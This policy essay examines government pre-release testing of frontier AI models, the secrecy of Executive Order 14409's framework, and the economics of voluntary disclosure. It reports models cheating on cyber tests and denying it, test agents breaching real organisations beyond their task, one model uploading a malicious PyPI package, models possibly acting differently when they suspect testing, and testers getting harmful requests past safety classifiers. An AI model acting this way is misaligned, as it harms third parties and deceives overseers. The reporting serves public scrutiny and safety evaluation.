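NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with weaker safeguards, which implies that they don't always do so. Evaluators can't easily check that the version the developer prepares for them is as capable as the one the company's own engineers use. An earlier snapshot of the model, or one without the company's best tools, might perform worse than the product eventually released. Sending such a version by mistake could mislead evaluators as badly as sending it deliberately.

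### Running the tests

Evaluators have more control over the choice of tasks than over any other part of testing. In the United States, evaluators can come from several agencies. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government that the testing centre convenes. This means a weapons scientist, for example, can contribute a question that the centre's own engineers would not have known to ask.

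Scoring is hard because models can cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI checked whether five frontier models would cheat in its cyber tests. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A model that finds the answer in a file the evaluators forgot to remove, for example, gets the same score as one that solved the problem, so anyone who reads only the score will overestimate the cheating model's ability.

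A model can also reach the right result but do damage on the way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test checking only whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, would miss a serious mistake made along the way. Evaluators therefore need a record of every step. When the model runs on the developer's computers, evaluators may depend on the developer for part of that record, such as the model's written reasoning.

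The government's own tests can also go wrong. In August UK AISI reported that, during a cyber evaluation, its agents had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. During the pause, developers may have had to release models without the most demanding British tests or delay the release.

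### Flaws that government testers found

Evaluators can tell a developer about a flaw, but the developer decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead anyway. NIST calls the resulting product improvements voluntary.

In a 2025 account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic said the government testers had found flaws it had missed in early versions of the classifiers that are supposed to stop Claude from giving dangerous help. The testers discovered that adding certain text to a conversation could get a harmful request past the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. The testers also developed a more general method of disguising harmful exchanges. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, because a fix aimed at that one method would not have stopped similar ones.

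Anthropic gave the testers versions of the system with different levels of protection, internal documents and the scores that its classifiers assigned to their attempts. A tester who can see a score move from "dangerous" towards "harmless" knows that an attack is getting closer to working, whereas an outsider sees only another refusal. Criminals would not have had this help, so the case doesn't show how quickly they would have found the same flaws.

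The account also comes from the company itself and describes flaws it had already repaired. A developer has less reason to publicise a warning that it ignored. Even so, the case is evidence against the idea that only the developer can know its system well. To find these flaws, the testers needed skill in attacking safeguards and the company's permission to try, but not secret intelligence or years of experience in training Claude.

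### What UK AISI has published

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. Like its US counterpart, it relies on developers to provide models before launch. AISI says it also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It has published much more about its recent tests than the US centre.

On 1 December 2026 the institute reported the results of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and intended as its hardest cyber test. Each model had to gain control of the part of the network that held sensitive research, and the institute had not deliberately planted a route to it. The figures for the three OpenAI models come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

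| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100 percent. A model with a true rate of 78 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. Still, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test is too large to be due to chance.

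Twelve runs at the median cost would come to only about $2,000. The five months of skilled work beforehand cost more, and the test was beaten much sooner than the institute had hoped. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Even with access to earlier models, government experts had not foreseen what the next ones would do.

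The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or human guidance could help the models do more. That is a reasonable view of the models' abilities, but it is riskier to apply it to an attack on a real company. In the test, OpenAI's safeguards and some of the usual Windows protections were off, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

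The institute also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra on these tasks within about seven months of its release. Nobody will then be able to withdraw those models or make their users keep the safeguards on.

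### Why the US centre went quiet

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the president's new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking about the pause. The Associated Press found that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November.

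In October the centre, under the name CAISSI, issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for developers whose agents break the rules during training or testing. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are under control before they resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices drew on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models, but outsiders can no longer get a description of how a particular model performed.

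The government may still be running evaluations and learning from them without publishing reports. But a bank deciding whether to use a new model can't benefit from results that stay inside government, and other researchers can't check the method for errors. The developer can still publish its own account of a favourable result, and the public has no government report to compare it with.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

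Executive Order 14409, which prompted the pause, added a route to government testing in which national security agencies have the main role. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

Under the text the White House published, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks measure only a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

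The NSA's director sets the threshold. He consults other officials, but the order gives them no vote. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it notable that an intelligence agency has this job instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The firm also pointed out that classified criteria do not go through the public consultation that federal standards usually do. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

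Developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but the order does not explain how the NSA would find out. It provides for government access to models already covered. Presumably, though, somebody has to test a model, or at least look at the developer's results, before the director can decide that it is covered. A developer that never asked could keep the NSA from examining its model before release, unless the government used some other power.

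Under the order, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The general public may have to wait longer. If a developer planned to give a model to its first trusted partner, a bank, on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, so access could have started on 1 December 2026. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR, which would have moved the earliest start to 15 February.

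Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but far too little to design one like Zero Energy from scratch. Even the slower GPT-6 Astra would need only about three weeks to complete 12 Zero Energy runs of median length one after another, and evaluators could run several at once. If a model passed every test the evaluators had prepared, 90 days would have given them a better chance to build a harder one, but the longer wait would have put the company at a considerable disadvantage against its competitors.

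The order also requires "use" restrictions on access, along with confidentiality and other protections. The use restrictions could be very important to a developer because the NSA both repairs software flaws and exploits them for spying. The order does not settle whether an agency that receives a model for assessment may also use it to look for flaws to exploit.

Other parts of the order aim to put powerful models to defensive use. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, had 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws now called Gold Eagle. Ropes & Gray warned companies that a court might later order them to produce vulnerability data they had shared with the clearinghouse. CISA is supposed to help hospitals, small banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The models that most worry the NSA may therefore be the ones the government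 wants defenders to have.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on the benchmarks and the framework, so it does not remove powers the government already has under other laws. Later in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, then worked with the company on their security before making them available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out in July, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) reported that OpenAI initially planned to release the model only to customers the government had approved. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a test would have had good reason to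 consider the export controls on Anthropic's models.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been ready on time but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so companies whose models it would cover had helped to write the terms. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results.

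On 4 August the White House invited companies to a briefing, which Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. The administration had no plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order makes the benchmarks classified but does not do the same for the framework. On 3 August a White House official had told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

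There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret. If developers had the exact tasks, they could train a model to fail them to stay below the threshold, or prepare it so thoroughly that a pass meant little. An enemy might also learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. Neither argument applies to the rules on how long the government keeps a model or how it chooses trusted partners.

Secrecy about those rules can give the invited companies an advantage. A small developer outside the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised on the day of the meeting. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics said Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A bank or software company that becomes a trusted partner can find and fix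 its flaws before its competitors see the model. Foreign governments didn't know whether they could qualify as partners.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Mingyan Liu wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that the government had published neither a definition of a covered model nor criteria for trusted partners. She proposed that NIST publish the criteria and that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the evaluation standards. The NSA and other agencies would keep the final decision, and the benchmarks could remain classified.

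No public version of the framework had appeared by early December. CNA reported in October that CAISSI had a role in it, so the government had evidently not abandoned it. It is unclear which developers have joined, whether the NSA's director has declared any model covered, or whether anyone has used the full 30 days. Semafor had reported that the framework would probably resemble the reviews already under way. If so, companies may have noticed little change when it took effect.

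On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed the president's separate accord on self-policing. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those dates apply to the companies' checks on themselves, not to government testing under the June order.

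### Moving the centre's officials towards the White House

CAISI lacked stable leadership while the government was creating the new system. In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his own job.

In October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

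A White House official justified the plan by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If evaluators found a model dangerous a week before its release, they could reach someone with the power to act much sooner if they worked with the president's advisers than if they went through a department. Supporters also think the move could give a very small centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

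Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions with such large public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

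The critics' concern is justified, but the centre's independence was already weak. The instruction to stop publishing came in June, while the centre still reported through the Commerce Department, so being there had not protected it. The move could still weaken its independence further, because staff who work directly for the president's advisers may hesitate to write down a finding that would embarrass the administration or a company it favours. While the centre publishes no evaluation reports, nobody outside government would notice that the finding was missing.

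## Whether voluntary disclosure works when companies hold the knowledge

A defence contractor that receives a warning from the NSA gains some protection and risks little beyond a few hours of staff time if the warning is useless. A frontier AI developer that lets the government test an unreleased model takes a bigger risk. The company may have to delay or restrict the model if the tests go badly, and good results leave its plans to sell the model unchanged.

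Even a successful test can delay a model's release. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues told developers' customers to prepare for possible delays. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. A 30-day wait could therefore use up much of a model's lead over its rivals.

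| | Cyber warning from the government | AI model offered for testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gives | Often nothing | Access to an unreleased product |
| What it gets | A lead on intruders in its own network | Expert testing, and perhaps better standing with the government |
| What bad news means for it | Work to remove the intruders | Delay, restrictions or bad publicity |
| Who suffers if nobody shares | Mainly the company and its customers | Possibly many people with no link to the company |

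The table leaves out the half of the cyber partnership in which the government wanted information from companies. Companies were much less eager to supply it. Even with the legal protections of the 2015 information-sharing act, few participants in CISA's automated feed contributed indicators. Disclosure by AI developers resembles this weaker half of the partnership.

So the third step of the argument, that the cyber partnership relied on the government's knowledge, is only partly right. That knowledge may explain why companies accepted warnings, but it doesn't explain why any of them sent the government their own records. Even the first explanation is uncertain, because the NSA's center also offered free scans and protected website lookups, which a small contractor might have wanted even if the agency knew no secrets.

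### What the government can still offer

The government still has things that AI developers want, most clearly expertise on harms. Anthropic, for example, could not have built the nuclear classifier alone. But the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 measure only cyber abilities, and a developer whose model is strong at hacking may learn little from the NSA that its own staff don't already know.

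Credibility could be worth more to a developer, because a bank has good reason to doubt the developer's account of its own product, and a government test could reassure it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI with cars, which government researchers crash-test before sharing the data with the public. But a developer can't point a doubtful customer to a government report while CAISSI publishes nothing. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some value in it.

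Government help with security is valuable to a company whose model weights foreign spies want to steal, but the government would struggle to make that help conditional on the company's cooperation. It has its own reasons to keep the weights out of foreign hands, so it could hardly withhold a warning about a spy because the developer had refused a test.

Contracts give the government more leverage. The June order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues think companies that do so may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources and become trusted partners. But an agency that refuses to buy the best model also hurts itself, which may be why the NSA used Mythos Preview despite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

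The government may also be able to let developers talk to each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to coordinate the pace of development but has said this could breach antitrust law without a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. In the September accord, the signatories say they will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. That would help, but a voluntary document probably could not protect companies from a private lawsuit.

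### Why silence can give a company away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to reveal what they know even without a reward or a legal requirement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a seller able to prove any true claim will eventually reveal all its evidence, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains. The company with the best news discloses it, so people suspect that a silent company has worse news. The company with the second-best news then wants to disclose too, and so on. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

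Suppose an AI model's risk level is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, where 5 is the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own model's level and can prove it. The regulator doesn't know the level unless the developer proves it, and it requires as many weeks of extra checks before release as the risk level it expects. A developer that proves its model is at level 2 waits two weeks.

If all the developers stay silent, the regulator expects each to have the average risk of 3, and every model waits three weeks. Developers at levels 1 and 2 can shorten their wait by disclosing. Once they do, only developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 are silent, and the regulator raises its estimate for a silent developer to 4.

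| Levels still silent | Wait for a silent developer | Who then gains by disclosing |
|---|---:|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 weeks | Levels 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 weeks | Level 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 weeks | Level 4 |
| 5 | 5 weeks | Nobody |

In the end only level 5 is silent, and the regulator knows exactly what its silence means.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that voluntary disclosure can fail because a company may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Suppose half the developers have no test results, perhaps because nobody has built a suitable test yet, and their models have an average risk of 3. The other half have results spread evenly over the five risk levels, so each level accounts for 10 percent of all developers.

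Levels 1, 2 and 3 disclose. Levels 4 and 5 can now stay silent among the untested developers. Together the silent developers make up 70 percent of the total, and the regulator's estimate of their risk is:

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.7 = 3.43

Developers at levels 4 and 5 wait 3.43 weeks instead of the 4 and 5 weeks they would wait if they disclosed. A level 3 developer still discloses, because it then waits only 3 weeks. The deception makes untested developers wait longer: their models have an average risk of 3, but they wait 3.43 weeks. Their extra waiting adds up to exactly the time that levels 4 and 5 avoid.

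### Untested models and the choice not to test

The more untested models there are, the easier it is for a developer to hide a dangerous one by staying silent. If only one developer in ten had no results, developers at level 4 would disclose, and those at level 5 would wait about 4.3 weeks. A government can therefore learn more from silence if it knows which tests a developer has run. Knowing this is difficult in frontier AI because new models need new tests. Until UK AISI had finished building Zero Energy, for example, any developer could truthfully say that it had no result from that test.

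In the example, voluntary disclosure gives a developer a reason to test its model, because it can disclose a good result and hide a bad one. A developer that tests waits 2.57 weeks on average, compared with 3.43 weeks for one that doesn't. Testing is worthwhile unless the burden of testing outweighs the 0.86 weeks it saves.

If a rule requires developers to share all their results and everyone obeys it, a silent developer can't be hiding anything, so the regulator assumes an average risk of 3. A developer that tests also waits three weeks on average, because it must report bad results as well as good ones. Testing therefore no longer saves time on average, and a developer that cares only about the wait would avoid even a cheap test.

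Suppose testing a model were as burdensome to every developer as a half-week delay. If disclosure were voluntary, every developer would test, because one that didn't would look as if it were hiding a bad result, and the regulator would learn each model's level. If developers had to share any results they had, none would test, and the regulator would learn nothing.

The example exaggerates a result that Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, derived for companies selling to consumers. In their model, a company that must disclose what it learns about risk still benefits from learning it, because it can adjust its price. But it benefits less than if it could hide bad news, so fewer companies acquire the information. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news disclosed under the voluntary rule outweighs the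 bad news that companies hide. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the starker conclusion that sellers fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

AI developers need to know what a model can do in order to sell it and design its safeguards, so a reporting duty would probably not stop testing altogether. It would more likely discourage tests that are useful mainly for revealing dangers, especially if the developers already suspected what they would find.

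The government could require the tests as well as the reports. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly regulate what companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster. A duty to disclose also works only if the government can find out when a company has withheld results.

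### When silence costs nothing

In the example, developers disclose because the regulator makes silent ones wait. Executive Order 14409 imposes no such wait and disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing. If silence carries no penalty and disclosure might lead to a delay, even a developer whose model is at level 1 is better off staying quiet. The successive disclosures that the theory predicts then don't happen, however well the government understands it.

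In practice, a developer that stays out of a voluntary disclosure scheme still takes some risks. It might lose contracts, and Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard by which others judge a company. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June also showed that the government can act against a particular developer without a licensing system.

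But a consequence can influence a developer only if the developer expects it, and the White House kept the framework's terms private. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not even said when companies would start using the framework. The title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests a related problem, which is that silence may be safest when a company doesn't know what its audience wants. For example, a model that finds thousands of software flaws might alarm one agency, while another might want to become a customer.

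### Where the model fits AI badly

The example assumes that a developer can prove its model's risk level. Tests rarely prove this, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. An incident described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much a model's judgement about whether it is being tested can matter. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

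Here the mistaken belief led to worse behaviour. A model could also behave well because it suspected it was being evaluated, and its developer's excellent result would then prove very little. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests would get the same score.

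Developers can also choose which evidence to show. A developer that ran 20 tests could publish the 12 with good results, and a regulator that didn't know about the other 8 might think it had seen everything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* cites Shin's 2003 work on this problem, in which a company holds many pieces of good and bad evidence and can reveal any selection. Theorists have found that companies don't disclose everything when nobody else knows how much evidence they have, which is usual with an unreleased AI model.

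The example also assumes that developers understand their own results. A developer that can't judge an answer about nuclear weapons might report level 2 in good faith when weapons scientists would say level 5.

Finally, the developers in the example care only about their next release. Real companies deal repeatedly with the same officials, customers and rivals, and their staff may think some things are wrong to hide. This may help explain why two developers published damaging information in the summer of 2026, even though the theory suggests they could have kept quiet.

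### Two disclosures that hurt the developer

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed just over a week earlier that its models had breached Hugging Face. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its test runs, six of which led to the three breaches. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a sealed network, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet.

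Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real and carried on. Mythos 5's malicious package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

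Anthropic could probably have hidden the incidents for some time, because the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It informed the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The speed is impressive, but the earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice it.

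OpenAI disclosed a danger before it had caused an incident. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" cyber abilities, the level above "High" in its safety rules. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before. The company believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

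The rating caused delays and inconvenience for OpenAI. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. At launch it planned to limit the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some of the disruption was due to the Hugging Face attack rather than the rating. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its defences, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for extra work on safeguards.

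The announcement was also good advertising. The post confirming the rating reported a perfect score on a hacking benchmark and called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date". A customer who wanted help finding flaws in its own software could easily read "Critical" as a recommendation. Because a model that broke into the wrong company has little commercial appeal, Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence that developers will publish bad news.

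### Reputation, liability and fear of regulation

Reputation best explains why Anthropic published when it did. After OpenAI's disclosure, customers and journalists were bound to wonder whether other developers had experienced similar accidents, and silence would have looked worse than before. Anthropic's report also compares the two cases in the company's favour. It points out that Anthropic found the breaches through its own review, and that its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to escape.

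This is a small version of unravelling, with customers and the press in place of the regulator. It has the same weakness, because a company that never examines its records can truthfully say it knows of no incident. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews but couldn't make them.

Fear of lawsuits better explains why Anthropic told the victims. An organisation would have had a stronger complaint if it later discovered the break-in and learned that Anthropic had known. Ropes & Gray had also warned that companies could face claims under computer crime law over what their AI agents did. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk lawsuits if they withhold bad news. In the model, this risk reduces the disclosure of good news, but stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Liability is a weaker explanation for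 why OpenAI disclosed its rating, because Astra had no known victims. Still, OpenAI might have worried about how a secret rating would look in court if the model later caused harm.

The need for compulsory disclosure also depends on the kind of liability. Polinsky and Shavell find that if companies must pay for all the harm their products do, however careful they were, consumers no longer need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. This finding doesn't carry over well to frontier AI, because a developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a major attack on a power grid, and the government would want to prevent the attack, not just see the victims compensated.

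Fear of new regulation seems the weakest of the three explanations. In July and August the administration was designing a voluntary framework and showed no sign of wanting a law. Admitting to a break-in could also make regulation more likely. A developer had more reason to fear a decision aimed at its own products, like the June export controls, and openness might have helped it keep officials' trust. The accord the companies signed in September mentions that its steps might one day become law, but both disclosures were already public by then.

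OpenAI explained that it believed in being transparent about such a change. This may well be true, but it doesn't exclude the other motives, and two cases are too few for anyone outside the companies to tell which motives mattered. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern. Any developer that found something and hid it would be missing from the evidence.

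Most disclosures have also come too late to prevent the harm. Sanger (2026) observed in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that companies had discovered virtually all the known cases of misbehaving agents after the fact. OpenAI's Critical rating is a valuable exception because the company warned people about a model before its release.

### The case for voluntary terms

Speed is the simplest argument for keeping disclosure voluntary. OpenAI published its concern about Astra within a day of forming it, without waiting for a regulator to decide whether the results met a legal definition. The White House had 60 days just to design its framework. But voluntary disclosure also lets companies report slowly, and OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened.

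A developer might also trust officials with more information if it had chosen to involve them. When Anthropic showed government testers its classifiers' scores, for example, it gave them information that a law requiring access to the model might not have covered. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a voluntary scheme that would make such trust less risky. Developers would report to government but not to competitors, and an incident report would describe the dangerous use without revealing the model's architecture or training methods. Developers could share particularly sensitive findings with only some agencies.

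Requiring companies to disclose what they know might make them less candid. Their lawyers may remove anything the law doesn't require. An engineer who would have told a government tester "this result worries me, though I can't explain it" might say nothing if the remark could be used as evidence against her employer. The economic models support a related point, that companies may look for less bad news if they have to report it. The models don't show that AI developers would do this, and the argument suits companies that want to avoid regulation.

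Voluntary terms don't guarantee candour either. According to KSL, three researchers said in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired them, and they wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is their side of a dispute, but it shows that a government relying on a company's goodwill also depends on what employees feel able to say internally. Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law".

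Others with experience of voluntary schemes are divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, October 2026) called a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading developers "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the Biden administration's voluntary pledge of 2023, told Sanger that those who wrote it had known at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. Buchanan has also consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so he is hardly an opponent of the industry. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as transparency gets more expensive for companies. Their prediction fits the disclosure model, in which a developer reveals its results only while disclosure costs it less than silence.

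It may be possible to keep participation voluntary but make promises binding. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a mathematical model of companies racing to dominate a market with AI. In the model, punishing every company that takes risks can produce bad outcomes for society. Letting companies choose whether to promise to act safely, and punishing those that break the promise, produces good outcomes in all the short races the paper considers. The September accord includes a voluntary promise but no legal penalty for breaking it.

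This supports the fourth step of the argument, that a partnership copied from cyber defence needs changing. The change could be a penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, rather than a general duty to disclose. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back gradually if they take part in good faith. A developer with $50 million at stake would have a clear reason to report an embarrassing result. But somebody would have to judge whether the developer had acted in good faith, and an agency that knew only what the developer had told it could not do that reliably.

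## Other ways for governments to obtain the knowledge

A government that can't rely on companies to volunteer what they know can employ its own experts, legally require companies to report, draw on outside evaluators, or use its power as a customer. None of these supplies all the information, skill and authority that a government may lack.

| Route | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
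| Public testing capacity | Some, if the developer gives access | Yes | No |
| Legal duties | Yes, but only what the law covers and the company has noticed | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, if the developer lets them in and they can report what they find | Yes, on loan | No |
| Purchasing power and coercion | Some, mostly about models the government buys | No | Yes, over suppliers |

### Public testing capacity

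A government with its own experts can challenge a developer's test results. CAISSI has $10 million a year for this work, and UK AISI has roughly $80 million. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, CAISSI could hire 33 and would have almost nothing left for computing. UK AISI could hire 200 and still have $20 million.

CAISSI would struggle to recruit even those 33. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, and an experienced engineer at a frontier developer can earn several times that, much of it in shares.

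Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become the centre's director in April 2026. He held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports, also citing the Post, that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

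Such an appointment calls for caution because a former Anthropic researcher may trust old colleagues too readily or hope to work with them again, even after giving up their shares. If the centre had praised an Anthropic model and criticised one from xAI, xAI could have blamed the director's past. But most people who learn to get the best performance out of a frontier model do so at frontier developers, so a centre that refused to hire their former employees would exclude much of the skill it needs.

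Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. His background in government science avoided the objection to Burns, but he left after three months, and the administration didn't explain why.

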